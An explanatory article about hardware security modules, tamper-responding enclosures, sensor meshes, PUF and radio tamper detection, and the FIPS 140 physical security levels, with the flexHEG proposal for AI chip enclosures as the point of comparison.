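# Hardware security modules and FIPS 140 physical security as a precedent for AI chip enclosures

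## What is a hardware security module, and why is it compared with an enclosure for AI chips?

A hardware security module (HSM) is a dedicated computer that stores and uses cryptographic keys inside a protected enclosure. Banks use HSMs to check the PINs that customers type at cash machines, and the organisations that run the internet's naming system keep its most important signing key in them. A good HSM responds to a break-in by erasing its keys, a process called zeroization, so that the intruder cannot get them. The US government grades this physical protection on four levels under a standard called FIPS 140.

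Researchers have proposed similar enclosures for AI accelerators, which are processors (such as data-centre GPUs) built for training and running AI models. They want to build rules about a chip's use into the hardware and stop the chip's holder from disabling them. HSMs are a precedent because engineers have been sealing computers against people with physical access for about fifty years, and laboratories certify the results. How well the precedent applies depends on what each enclosure has to protect.

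### Keys, PINs and bank staff

A cryptographic key is a secret number that controls how a mathematical procedure scrambles data. The procedure can be public. In 1973, the US standards agency now called NIST asked for proposals for a national encryption standard. *The Economic Impacts of NIST's Data Encryption Standard (DES) Program* (Leech and Chinworth, 2001) reports that one of the agency's criteria was that security should depend on the key, not on keeping the method secret. The agency adopted the winning design, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), in 1976.

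The security of a bank's cash machine cards can depend on a single secret key. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) describes the method that most cash machines used at the time. The bank takes an account number, say 8807012345691715, and encrypts it with DES under a secret "PIN key". The result begins with A2CE. Replacing A with 0, B with 1 and so on turns those four characters into 0224, the account's "natural PIN". To let customers choose their own PINs, the bank adds an offset digit by digit, so 0224 plus 6565 gives 6789. The offset adds no security, so anyone who obtains the PIN key can forge a working card for any customer of the bank.

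Bank staff were best placed to get hold of the PIN key. IBM's early encryption products performed only the encryption step and left everything else to a program on the bank's mainframe, where a system programmer could easily find the key. Technicians at one bank found they could work out customers' PINs on their test equipment, and some sold local criminals the PINs of stolen cards. Anderson collected such cases while advising customers who were suing British banks, and he did not name all the banks involved, so the cases are better evidence of what could go wrong than of how often it did. The designers' original goal was only to prevent systematic fraud unless at least two members of staff colluded.

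Banks moved the keys off the mainframe and into separate hardware. In *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, Anderson credits the engineer Mohamed Atalla with the idea, in the 1970s, of a sealed black box for managing bank PINs. Banks had realised that commercial operating systems would probably never protect PINs well enough, particularly from insiders. Utimaco's *The Benefits of Atalla Key Block* says that the Atalla Corporation was founded in 1973 and that its product, the "Atalla Box", encrypted PINs and cash machine messages. Leech and Chinworth list the company among IBM's early competitors and treat cash machines as a major reason why a commercial market for encryption appeared.

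The first HSMs were small computers in strong metal cases. They held their keys in static RAM, a kind of memory that normally loses its contents when the power goes off, and the power line to that memory ran through switches on the lid. Opening the lid cut the power and destroyed the keys. This happened routinely, because a maintenance crew had to open the case to change the batteries. The bank's key custodians then loaded the keys again, and in the more careful arrangements they did so from two or three components that different departments kept in different safes. (Later designs wrap the electronics in a sensor mesh, a dense pattern of conductors whose electrical properties change if someone cuts or moves it.)

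Banks were slow to adopt security modules. At least 1,000 US members of Visa and Mastercard processed their own transactions. Salesmen told Anderson that only about 300 of these processing centres had bought and installed modules by late 1990, so the rest presumably still relied on trusting their programmers.

### What an HSM does all day

NIST's glossary entry *Hardware Security Module (HSM)* defines an HSM as a device that safeguards cryptographic keys and performs cryptographic processing. It does both because some keys are in constant use. A bank, for example, needs its PIN key for every transaction and cannot keep taking it out of storage. Data goes into the HSM, the HSM applies the key, and only the result comes out.

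When a customer withdraws cash from another bank's machine, the keypad encrypts the PIN as the customer types it. An HSM at the bank that owns the machine decrypts the PIN and immediately re-encrypts it under a key that this bank shares with the bank that issued the card. Each further switching point on the route repeats this translation. According to IEEE's *Automated teller machine*, the PIN never appears in readable form outside a boundary that responds to tampering. In the system Anderson described in 1993, banks also set up new working keys every morning and sent them to one another encrypted under longer-lived keys. The mainframe programmers handled only encrypted PINs and encrypted keys.

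The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Hardware Security Module (HSM)* lists three common uses for HSMs, which are payments, digital identity systems and public key infrastructure, the chains of digital signatures that computers use to verify who they are communicating with. The internet's domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses, has such a chain. The private key at its root is kept in HSMs inside locked safes in locked rooms, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). Staff take the HSMs out for formal ceremonies. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) records one in El Segundo, California, on 12 August 2026, held to sign the key that the system would use in the fourth quarter and to destroy two HSMs. Replacing HSMs can be laborious. ICANN, the body responsible for the root, reports that an upgrade to new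 HSMs required generating a new root key, which it first published in January 2025, with the final changeover scheduled for October 2026.

### Resistant, responding and evident

A thief can steal a key, unlike cash, by copying it and leaving the original in place, so the owner may not notice. Steve Weingart, an engineer at IBM, made this point in his 2000 survey, *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems*. Strong walls are therefore not enough on their own. The survey sorts the available defences into three kinds.

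Tamper-resistant devices are hard to break into. Everyday examples are bank vaults and the thick steel cases of cash machines, which force an intruder to bring heavy tools and spend time. Weight also helps, but Weingart mentions thieves who had started dragging whole cash machines away with chains and four-wheel-drive vehicles. Worse, when a device has no other protection, the owner may never learn of the loss if the intruder works neatly and replaces any material removed.

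Tamper-responding devices, like burglar alarms, detect a break-in as it happens and act on it. An audible alarm may be enough if guards are nearby, but an unattended device has to erase or destroy its secrets. It can be light and portable because it does not depend on thick walls. The idea is older than electronics. Anderson notes in *Tamper Resistance* that the Russians printed one-time pads, sheets of single-use key, on cellulose nitrate so that they would burn furiously. Such measures needed someone awake and willing to burn the keys, and surprise attacks often captured them first. Designers therefore built some mechanical cipher machines so that opening the case erased the key settings, which is the principle of the lid switch.

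Tamper-evident devices show afterwards that a break-in happened, but they do not prevent it. Weingart's examples include white paint that "bleeds" red when scratched and tape that shows signs of removal. The method can reveal very small penetrations, but only if someone routinely inspects the device.

Real products combine the three. For example, if a tamper-evident layer covers a tamper-responding one, an inspector who checks the device regularly may catch a multi-day attack before it reaches the sensors underneath.

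### The flexHEG proposal

The best-developed plan for enclosing AI chips is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. David Dalrymple first conceived it, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets it out for ARIA, a British research funding agency. One of its two parts is a guarantee processor, a small general-purpose computer, ideally with an open-source design. It sits between the accelerator and the outside world and can read the data and instructions passing between them. It can sign statements about the accelerator's work, for example that training a certain model took less than a stated amount of computation, without disclosing the exact amount. Its firmware can also enforce rules, such as requiring particular safety features in any training run above some size. The chip's owner alone, a quorum of states, or someone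 in between could set those rules. The guarantee processor could also block the accelerator unless the chip's holder installs an approved update at regular intervals, perhaps every three months.

The second part is a secure enclosure around the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor. Without it, an owner with a soldering iron and some skill could try to route signals around the guarantee processor. When the enclosure's sensors detect tampering, a response circuit wipes all secrets on both chips, including the private key that signs the statements. It can optionally also ruin the accelerator by blowing many microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues want this circuit to be self-contained and separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. The companion engineering study, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne,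 2025), leaves open whether the enclosure would surround a single chip, a rack of servers or something larger.

The comparison with HSMs dates back to at least August 2024, when a memo on AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's website, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, named a "FIPS 140-style active mesh" as one way to detect an intrusion. Petrie and Aarne also observe that enclosures have protected cryptographic processors for decades. They suggest certifying the guarantee processor through a process like that of FIPS 140-3, the newer version of the standard, but they think nation-states could probably defeat the best enclosures now on sale.

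### Keeping a secret and keeping a rule in force

Suppose a thief steals a bank's HSM and drills into it to get the PIN key. If zeroization works, the HSM erases the key before the drill reaches it, and the attack fails. The thief still has the circuit boards, but the bank can load its keys into another HSM and continue operating.

An HSM's enclosure protects secret keys, so erasing the keys when someone breaks in ends the attack. An enclosure for an AI chip may also have to help enforce a rule, such as a treaty's ban on training certain models. A data centre operator who cuts into the enclosure to train a banned model wants the chip's computing power, and erasing the keys removes that power only if the chip cannot work without them.

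Some of the flexHEG designers' goals do involve keeping secrets. If the accelerator holds a company's model and the attacker wants to steal it, the problem is similar to the bank's. Attestation, a device's signed statement about its identity and the software it runs, is also similar because it depends on a private key. A device that has lost the key can no longer produce a valid statement. Petrie and Aarne propose that each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal, so that somebody investigates if the signals stop. They argue that a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for checking past use, provided that nobody could open a large number of devices without detection. This works against a covert adversary, an attacker who will cheat only if unlikely to be caught.

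A tamper response that only stops chips from signing certificates of compliance does not work against an adversary who does not mind being seen to break the rules, such as a government that has decided to abandon an agreement. To hold such a government to a rule about future use, the tamper response has to permanently disable the accelerator before the attacker can disable the guarantee processor.

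The manufacturer could make the accelerator depend on a secret by encrypting its firmware, or the finely tuned settings that the chip needs to run, and having the enclosure supply the key. The key might come from a physical unclonable function (PUF), which derives it from tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure wall, so that cutting the wall destroys the key. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that an attacker needs to obtain the decrypted firmware only once to unlock all of the attacker's devices, and that a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

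The alternative is to destroy the hardware. Petrie and Aarne list charged capacitors that send a damaging voltage through the chip, and antifuses, tiny connections that close permanently under high voltage. Designers could scatter millions of antifuses through the circuit. Petrie and Aarne also list a more experimental option, nanothermite, which burns hot enough to wreck components on the chip's surface. Banking offers little experience with these methods. The closest examples are military devices, and Anderson notes that some of these seal memory chips in steel cans with a small thermite charge.

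The 2024 memo required that any technically viable way around the check, even highly sophisticated physical tampering, leave the device permanently inoperable. Petrie and colleagues relaxed this a year later. They treat enforced rules as one possible configuration and verification as a major alternative, and they expect early versions to need occasional physical inspection. There is also a practical reason to be cautious about disabling a device permanently. When a maintenance crew opened an early HSM and wiped its keys, the custodians typed them in again, but an accelerator that destroys itself because a sensor misfired has to be scrapped.

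## How does a tamper-responding enclosure detect an attack and destroy its secrets?

Early HSMs detected tampering with a switch on the lid, so an attacker could cut through the side without triggering it, and the keys stayed in memory. Over the following decades, IBM and other makers replaced the switch with sensors that surround the whole device. Like the early HSMs, these devices respond to tampering by cutting the power to the key memory.

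### From a switch to a sensor mesh

Makers first added tilt switches and photocells, which respond to light entering the case. According to *Tamper Resistance*, the hardest person to stop was then the maintenance engineer, who had a legitimate reason to open the box. A dishonest engineer could switch off the alarms during one service call and steal the keys during a later one. Around the turn of the century, makers of good HSMs therefore began to separate the parts that need servicing, such as batteries, from the core, which consists of the processor, key memory, sensors and alarm circuits. They potted the core, which means they set it in a solid block of hard, opaque epoxy. An intruder would now have to cut or drill into the epoxy, which the guard accompanying the engineer was supposed to notice.

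In practice, the guard rarely understood the repair. An engineer left alone for a short time could scrape the epoxy away with a knife and probe a chip. Anderson says success only takes patience, although in theory the epoxy damages the components as it comes off. One good contact can be enough, because an attacker can work out the key by watching a single bit position throughout a DES or RSA calculation.

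The barrier itself therefore had to detect cutting and respond to it. IBM had already built an early example in the mid-1980s, for a system called µABYSS. Engineers wound loops of fine nichrome wire loosely around the circuitry, embedded both in epoxy and connected the wire to a sensing circuit. Milling, etching or a laser would break the wire, and the circuit would erase the keys. But an attacker could slowly sandblast the epoxy until the wire showed at the surface, then connect a bypass around the section to be cut so that the current kept flowing.

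Weingart, who worked on µABYSS, describes ways to make such a bypass harder. The wire should have a high resistance, so that the circuit can measure small changes as well as complete breaks. The winding pattern also affects how much a short changes the resistance. If the wire makes 100 turns around the box in one continuous coil, a short between two neighbouring turns bypasses one turn and lowers the resistance by about 1%. If the wire instead runs out and folds back alongside itself, two neighbouring strands may be almost the whole length of the wire apart, and a short between them can remove most of the resistance. The insulation should match the potting in appearance, so that a machinist can't see where the wire lies, and in chemistry, so that a solvent that dissolves the potting also dissolves the insulation and causes a short.

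IBM's 4753, launched in 1991, replaced the wire with a membrane printed in conductive ink, inside a more durable material of similar chemistry. Its successor, the 4758, had four overlapping zigzag conductors doped into a urethane sheet. The potting around the sheet was chemically similar, which made the conductors hard to find and even harder to connect to. Copper lines on an ordinary circuit board would have been much cheaper, but Weingart rates them as less secure. They are regular and easy to isolate, and an attacker who finds one can easily attach a wire that feeds the detector a false reading.

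The width of a mesh's lines determines the smallest hole it can reliably detect. According to *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2018), if the lines and the gaps between them are both of width w, a drill of diameter 3w will sever a line wherever it lands. If a second layer of lines covers the gaps, a diameter of 2w is enough.

Commercial products vary widely. *Tamper Proof, Tamper Evident Encryption Technology*, by Isaacs, Morris and colleagues, describes the package IBM developed with the materials company W. L. Gore for its later coprocessors. Immler and colleagues report that the IBM 4765 has four layers of lines with no visible gaps. The lines on the most sensitive layer are at most 300 micrometres apart, and the layout differs from one device to the next. HP's Atalla module has a single loop with lines and gaps 1 mm wide,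 so by the same geometry a drill must be at least 3 mm wide to be certain of triggering it. Both products nevertheless hold certificates at the highest FIPS level.

### The layers of the 4758

The 4758 was the first commercial product to pass FIPS 140-1 level 4, the top grade at the time. An attacker working inwards reaches the potting first. It hides the mesh and makes careful cutting difficult, because the mesh is uneven and a tool held at a constant depth will probably cut into it somewhere. The mesh is the next layer, and a circuit inside the device continuously measures its resistance.

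Behind the mesh is a solid aluminium shield. Computers give off weak radio signals as they work, and these can reveal what they are calculating. The shield blocks this side channel. Anderson explains that it sits inside the mesh so that nobody can cut a slot in the metal to serve as an antenna without going through the sensor first. (Weingart's account of what appears to be the same design has the potted assembly in a metal case that also resists machining, so the two descriptions differ on where the metal is.)

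The power cable has to pass through all these layers, and it can also leak information, because a chip draws slightly different amounts of current for different operations. The designers put a low-pass filter on the supply to let steady current in and block signals at the frequencies the internal circuits use. Weingart reports that tests of the design found no weakness to power analysis.

The centre of the enclosure contains the processor, encryption circuits, environmental sensors and the static RAM that holds the keys. A battery keeps the memory and alarm circuits running when the host computer is off.

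### From a broken conductor to an empty memory

If a drill bit cuts one of the conductors in the mesh, current stops flowing through it. If the bit is metal and touches two lines at once, the resistance drops instead. In either case, the monitoring circuit measures a value outside the permitted range and triggers the response circuit.

The response circuit cuts the supply to the key memory and connects the memory's power pin to ground through a very low-resistance path called a crowbar, which quickly drains the remaining charge. The memory cells cannot hold their values without power. Other circuitry removes any copies of the keys from the processor and its registers. This process does not require running a program or writing any data.

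The keys are kept in static RAM because it needs power to hold its contents. Flash and other non-volatile memory doesn't, so an attacker could switch the device off, cut out the chip and read it later. Erasing such memory is also unreliable. Anderson reports that in 2005 the Cambridge researcher Sergei Skorobogatov extracted data from microcontrollers' flash memory after it had been erased several times.

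The HSM needs a battery because it keeps its keys in static RAM, which loses its contents without power. The tamper alarm needs the battery just as much, because without it an attacker could unplug the HSM and cut through the mesh undetected.

Weingart compares cutting the power with overwriting the memory and physically destroying it. Government specifications have favoured overwriting the memory several times with zeros and then ones, but this takes longer than cutting the power and needs a working power supply during the attack. Weingart considers physical destruction the only completely reliable way to erase data. A chip could destroy itself with barely a sign on the outside of its metal package. Designers usually reserve this method for the most sensitive equipment.

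The enclosure must also respond faster than an attacker can break in. Weingart warns that a shaped explosive charge can penetrate a package at nearly 25,000 feet per second, or about 7.6 km/s. At that speed it crosses a centimetre in just over a microsecond, and it could disable the erasing circuit before the memory loses power. The attacker would then have between a few seconds and a minute to reconnect power to the memory.

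### Why the device also measures cold, radiation and voltage

Cutting the power does not always erase keys held in static RAM. If the memory is cold enough, it can hold its contents for seconds or even hours after losing power, and X-rays can burn the stored values into the chip. An attacker who chilled or irradiated the device first could then break through the mesh and recover the keys even after the alarm cut the power. The 4758 therefore has temperature and radiation sensors that trigger erasure before cold or radiation can prevent it from working.

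Unusual supply voltages can stop the erasing circuit from working or make a processor misread its instructions. The voltage monitor needs a reference that does not vary with the supply, because if the two drifted together, the monitor would not detect the change.

Radiation is harder to monitor cheaply. A phototransistor can measure its current intensity, but the damage depends on the total dose, so a weak source left in place long enough could do damage while staying below the alarm level. When Weingart wrote in 2000, no small, cheap, low-power sensor for the total dose existed. Designers could reduce the risk by regularly inverting or scrambling the stored keys, so that no memory cell held the same value for years.

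Only some unusual readings justify erasing the keys. Weingart recommends that designers work out a safe operating envelope, the combinations of voltage, temperature and other conditions in which the circuit behaves predictably. When the supply voltage drops normally during shutdown, stopping the processor is enough. If the temperature goes beyond the safe range, the device should erase its keys and refuse to run.

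### False alarms and the cost of a battery

Sensitive alarms also react to harmless events. Weingart mentions infrared sensors that went off when the morning sun came through a window, and ultrasonic sensors that reacted to moving air. Piezoelectric sheets, which produce a voltage under pressure, can be too sensitive to vibration and still miss a slow puncture. A designer can raise the alarm threshold to avoid false alarms, but some real attacks will then go undetected.

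Anderson considers temperature the worst source of trouble. An aircraft hold can reach −40 °C, which is cold enough that memory may not erase reliably, so a device that responds correctly to cold may destroy its secrets on the way to the customer. Anderson's group bought cryptographic modules on eBay and found them dead on arrival. Military equipment, however, has to work from −55 °C to +155 °C, so its manufacturers cannot treat cold as an attack.

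IBM specified the 4765 for operation only between +10 °C and +35 °C. IBM has to arm the alarm at the factory, since an attacker could otherwise open the device in transit, and the battery has to power the alarm throughout the journey. Immler and colleagues say that such devices usually travel by priority shipping in insulated boxes with gel packs. The battery also rules out long storage, because once it is flat the keys are gone and the owner can no longer be sure that nobody has opened the enclosure.

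The battery also limits how well the alarm can work. For the battery to last for years, the monitoring circuit has to use very little power, and Obermaier and Immler (2018) argue in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* that this conflicts with making sensitive measurements. They accept that battery-backed enclosures have the advantage of responding instantly, but would put more effort into enclosures that need no battery.

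### Deriving the key from the enclosure

The physical unclonable function (PUF), which the flexHEG designers suggest for locking an accelerator's firmware, can remove the need for a battery. The device measures its own enclosure at every start and derives the key from the measurement, so it holds no key while the power is off.

Immler and colleagues built covers of this kind from ordinary flexible circuit board. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) analyses the measurements. In a related version that wraps around the whole circuit, two layers each contain 16 copper electrodes, 0.1 mm wide and 0.1 mm apart. Each crossing between electrodes in different layers has a small capacitance, which is the charge it stores per volt applied. The device compares pairs of crossings and keeps only the differences, to reduce the effect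 of variations that affect whole electrodes in the same way. This gives 128 values, which together take about 50 milliseconds to measure.

Across 115 covers, the values had a standard deviation of 30 femtofarads (a femtofarad is a millionth of a billionth of a farad). Repeated measurements of the same cover varied by only 1.7 femtofarads. The values for 50 of the wrap-around envelopes were less spread out than those for the covers.

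The variation between covers is about 17 times as large as the noise, and this ratio determines how much secret information each value can provide. If the two were equal, the device would calculate a different key at each start. With a ratio of 17, it can sort each value into one of many narrow intervals and usually get the same interval at the next start. Earlier work on these enclosures used 40 intervals, each about 6.7 femtofarads wide, which gives roughly four bits of information per value.

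Noise will still push about one reading in twenty into a neighbouring interval, so the device needs error correction. In a simplified version of the method, a random number generator chooses a key at the factory, and the device encodes it as a list of 128 numbers with some redundancy. The device then adds each number to the corresponding measured interval and stores only the sums. If the first measurement falls in interval 7 and the first number of the encoded key is 3, the device stores 10. At the next start it measures 7 again, subtracts it from 10 and recovers the 3. If noise turns the 7 into an 8, the subtraction gives 2, and the decoder uses the redundancy in the rest of the list to correct the error. A drill hole changes many values by large amounts, so the decoder should fail and the secrets stored in the device should remain encrypted.

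### Telling a drill hole from a warm day

Error correction brings back the trade-off between false and missed alarms. The decoder must correct enough errors that the owner isn't locked out on a hot day, but not so many that it also corrects the errors caused by drilling and lets an attacker recover the key.

Garb and colleagues compared the changes caused by heat and by drilling, measured in steps of the measuring circuit, about 75 to a femtofarad. Warming a cover from 20 °C to 60 °C moved most values by less than 700 steps and none by more than about 1,500, and it widened the spread of the values by 207 steps. Drilling a hole 0.3 mm across, which destroys at least two electrodes, widened the spread by 787 steps. Dividing the range of values into too many intervals can hide this difference. In one common binary encoding, the error rates of a 60 °C cover and a drilled cover were distinguishable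 with up to 64 intervals but converged with more. A PUF enclosure meant to replace HP's Atalla module would also have to cope with more heat than these tests applied, because the module raises a tamper alarm only below −20 °C or above 100 °C.

One way to improve reliability is to ignore the least stable measurements, but then drilling in some places does not affect the key. Another is to correct only small errors. Garb and colleagues chose a wiretap code, a type of code designed to keep messages secret from an eavesdropper. They treat a warm or noisy enclosure as a slightly poor connection to the legitimate user and a drilled enclosure as a worse connection to the attacker. The code adds enough randomness that the key can be recovered only over the better connection. In simulation, the design gave 100 bits of security from a 306-bit secret, so an attacker would need about 2^100 guesses.

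Maringer and Hiller (2025), in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, asked how well any such code could do. In their main scenario, the attacker drills one hole while the power is off, taps the wire that carries the digitised measurements and switches the device on. The hole destroys 23 of the 128 values, or 18%, and the attacker reads the rest, so the attacker lacks only the information that the drill destroyed. The number of secure bits per value is therefore at most the number of bits the owner can reliably read from each value, multiplied by the fraction destroyed. With three bits per value, the limit is 3 × 0.18 = 0.54 secure bits per value, or about 69 bits for all 128.

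The usual requirement is at least 120 to 128 bits. Maringer and Hiller calculate that a practical design with three bits per value needs at least 459 values for 128-bit security. They show that 1,400 values would be enough even against a better-equipped attacker who destroys 36% of them but measures the rest perfectly. They also prove that previously used schemes cannot reach the required levels without leaking information through the stored sums, which is a reason for caution about the earlier simulation.

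The prototypes are also designed for attacks that make fairly large holes. Immler and colleagues designed their cover to detect holes of at least 0.3 mm and aimed for protection comparable to FIPS 140-2 level 3, the second-highest level. Lasers can make holes only a few hundredths of a millimetre wide, but Garb and colleagues argue that the shafts of commercial probing needles would not fit through an arbitrarily small hole, and that a thicker casing would keep the short, fine tips from reaching the circuits.

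Garb, Obermaier and Ferres combined the envelope with a small sensor chip and a key management system in an HSM design called FORTRESS. The design covers the device's whole life, including shipment. The owner can enrol the enclosure again because the key comes from a random number generator and the measurements are used only to protect it. If a rough journey permanently shifts the measurements, the device can generate a new key and store new sums, whereas a battery-backed HSM might arrive unusable. FORTRESS is a step towards a working product, but it does not yet have the field record of the battery-backed designs.

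### Radio waves instead of a mesh

A mesh has to wrap closely around the circuit and can't be resealed once opened, and both are drawbacks for something as large as a server. In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) instead filled a metal case with radio waves. The waves travel from one antenna to another, reflecting off everything inside on the way. A needle pushed into the case changes the reflections.

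The system compares the strength of the signal now, a, with the strength b that it recorded when the device was known to be intact. At each frequency it calculates

d = (a − b)² / (a² + b²)

which is 0 if nothing has changed and approaches 1 if the signals are very different. A signal that doubles in strength gives 0.2. The division gives weak frequencies as much influence as strong ones. The system averages d over 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 GHz and raises the alarm if the average crosses a threshold.

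A robot then pushed needles through holes in the lid. In an empty metal box, the system reliably detected a needle 0.1 mm thick once it was 16 mm deep. Detection was harder in a running server, because its fans moved and its processors heated and cooled. For the server, the researchers used a needle 1 mm thick and pushed it in 40 mm. They first recorded the server's normal behaviour and discarded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most. Over ten days, with the threshold set to give no false alarms, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. When radio chips costing less than $5 each replaced the laboratory instrument, it detected the needle at 90 to 108 positions.

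Those 117 positions were all in the part of the server that the antennas covered well. The needle could reach 170 positions, but the researchers left out the poorly covered region, which would need more antennas. The system is also insensitive close to the walls, presumably including the underside of the main circuit board. It still needs a battery, because after any loss of power nobody can trust that the detector is intact.

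*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, March 2025) shows how much trouble a single fan can cause for tamper detection. The team used a much narrower band of frequencies, 20 MHz wide, to avoid interfering with other radio services, and put a panel of 64 small reflectors in a desktop computer. Software can switch each reflector between two states, which changes how the waves travel around the case. The robot inserted a 0.3 mm needle 20 mm deep at 250 positions.

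| Reflector settings | Fan | Threshold set with | False alarms | Needles missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Off | Fan off | 0% | 24% |
| Random | On | Fan off | 83% | 7% |
| Random | On | Fan on | 0% | 77% |
| Tuned to cancel the fan | On | Fan off | 2.4% | 20% |
| Tuned to cancel the fan | On | Fan on | 0% | 23% |

With random reflector settings, the designer had to choose between constant false alarms and missing most of the needles. Tuning the reflectors while the fan was running removed nearly all of the fan's effect, but the system still missed at least a fifth of the needles.

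The reflectors can also counter an attack that the original design did not consider. An attacker with an identical computer could measure how a needle changes the signal, then transmit a second signal that cancels the change. If the reflectors are in a secret random arrangement, the attacker does not know what to cancel. In the bands where the reflectors had the most influence, the system missed fewer than 10% of such attempts. The researchers drilled the holes in advance and kept the measuring instrument outside the case, so a self-contained version that also detects drilling has yet to be built.

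## What do the four FIPS 140 levels require, and what does a certificate leave out?

A FIPS level specifies the kinds of protection a device must have, but not the smallest hole its sensors must detect, so the IBM 4765 and HP's Atalla module could earn the same level with very different meshes.

FIPS 140-3, the current version of the standard, is NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019). It covers hardware and software that protect sensitive but unclassified government information. It sets four levels in each of 11 areas, including physical security, operator authentication and self-tests. A product's overall level is the lowest it earns in any area, so its physical security level can be higher. For example, Apple labels some of its key storage hardware "SL2/PHY3", meaning level 2 overall and level 3 for physical security.

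### The physical requirements

The table gives the main physical requirements for a device made of several chips, such as an HSM. It follows AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), a guide to FIPS 140-3 for companies that build products around an AMD chip.

| Level | Enclosure | Response to tampering | Heat, cold and voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts with a standard protective coating | None | No requirement |
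| 2 | Adds tamper evidence and an opaque covering | None, but a break-in leaves traces | No requirement |
| 3 | Adds a strong or hard enclosure that resists probing through its openings | Erases unencrypted keys when someone opens a removable cover or door | Sensors in the device or tests in a laboratory |
| 4 | Adds tamper detection over the entire enclosure | Erases unencrypted keys when someone breaks through at any point | Sensors in the device, plus protection against fault injection |

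At level 3, a lid switch like those in the first HSMs could satisfy the response requirement, and a device sealed in hard potting with no cover to open may need no tamper sensor. Only level 4 requires something like the sensor mesh.

The laboratory has to test the device as well as check its design documents. *FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)* (Schaffer, 2020) sets out NIST's additions to the international test procedures. At levels 3 and 4, the tester checks the hardness of the enclosure or potting at the lowest and highest temperatures the vendor expects during use, storage or shipping. The tester also triggers zeroization, tries to use each erased key, and checks that the erasure was too quick for an attacker to obtain the keys. The requirement sets no time limit in seconds, so the vendor has to argue that its method is fast enough.

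### Heat, voltage and deliberate faults

Environmental failure protection (EFP) uses sensors and circuits to continuously measure temperature and voltage. If either goes outside the normal range, the device must shut down or erase its unencrypted keys. Environmental failure testing (EFT) is an alternative that needs no sensors. A laboratory takes the device outside its normal temperature and voltage ranges and confirms that it keeps working properly, shuts down, or erases the keys. Vendors can choose either option for level 3, but level 4 requires EFP.

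Weingart recommends erasing the keys in response to cold. A vendor can meet this requirement by shutting the module down instead, but that is a weaker response because it leaves the keys in chilled memory.

Fault injection means making a chip misbehave by disturbing its power, clock, temperature or circuitry. For example, a brief, well-timed drop in voltage can make a processor skip the instruction that checks a password. FIPS 140-3 requires protection against such attacks only at level 4.

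The new version made level 3 somewhat stricter. The older edition, which Utimaco (2021) summarises, mentioned EFP and EFT only at level 4. Level 3 now requires one or the other. Any tamper-evident seals must also carry unique numbers, so that an intruder can't replace a broken seal with an identical one.

### From a US standard to an international one

NIST published the first version, FIPS 140-1, in 1994 and the second in 2001. A 2007 draft of the third version proposed five levels, but NIST's *FIPS-140 -3, Revised DRAFT Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2009) went back to four. NIST did not reach a consensus on how to proceed until the international standards bodies ISO and IEC revised ISO/IEC 19790, their standard based on earlier versions of FIPS 140, in 2012.

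FIPS 140-3, approved in 2019, is only a few pages long because it refers to ISO/IEC 19790 for the requirements and ISO/IEC 24759 for the tests. NIST explained in the Federal Register (2019) that it used international standards because companies now build, sell and use commercial cryptography worldwide. NIST can still add its own tests and replace the annexes, which list things like approved encryption methods.

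According to NIST, the only major change in FIPS 140-3 was adding requirements on non-invasive attacks, which use side channels such as power consumption without opening the device. These requirements have had little effect so far. In November 2025, NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards* page still listed the revised test criteria for these attacks as a draft from August 2021. Crypto4A's *QASM Cryptographic Module FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* describes an HSM that NIST validated in August 2026 at level 3 overall and for physical security, but it lists non-invasive security as "N/A".

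ISO and IEC have since replaced the 2012 edition. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025) keeps the four levels and 11 areas, rewords and rearranges the requirements, and adds some new ones. Its annex on non-invasive attacks now incorporates an international standard for testing them, and a new annex covers secure development, manufacturing and operation. The standard also defines attestation, which the flexHEG designers need to prove what a chip has done. INCITS published an identical US edition, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), in October.

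The new edition did not automatically change what laboratories test. FIPS 140-3 tells readers to use the latest edition of the ISO documents, but Schaffer's test requirements specify the 2012 and 2017 editions. NIST's page still cited those two in November 2025, nine months after the new edition appeared. Laboratories were already preparing for a change, and *Highlights from ICMC 2025*, notes on an industry conference by the testing company atsec, mentions a session on the "gray areas" of the 2025 text.

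### From the vendor to the certificate

NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which issues the certificates. The vendor first hires an independent laboratory accredited under a US government scheme and gives it documents, including a diagram that labels the information passing along each connection in the device. The laboratory tests the product and sends a report to the programme's reviewers, who question the laboratory about it and issue a certificate when they are satisfied with the answers.

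NIST's *IUT List* (for "implementation under test") names products still at the laboratories, but the programme has little information about them and does not know when their reports will arrive. The public record of delays therefore covers only the later part of the process.

That part has often taken a year or more. The research project sec-certs collects snapshots of NIST's queue. Its *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Intel network component shows at least 341 days in the queue, from June 2025 to May 2026, including 250 days waiting for a review to begin. The ENFORCER R2, a tamper-responding device from Private Machines, was in the queue by 7 September 2025, according to sec-certs, and received its certificate 14 months later, on 9 November 2026.

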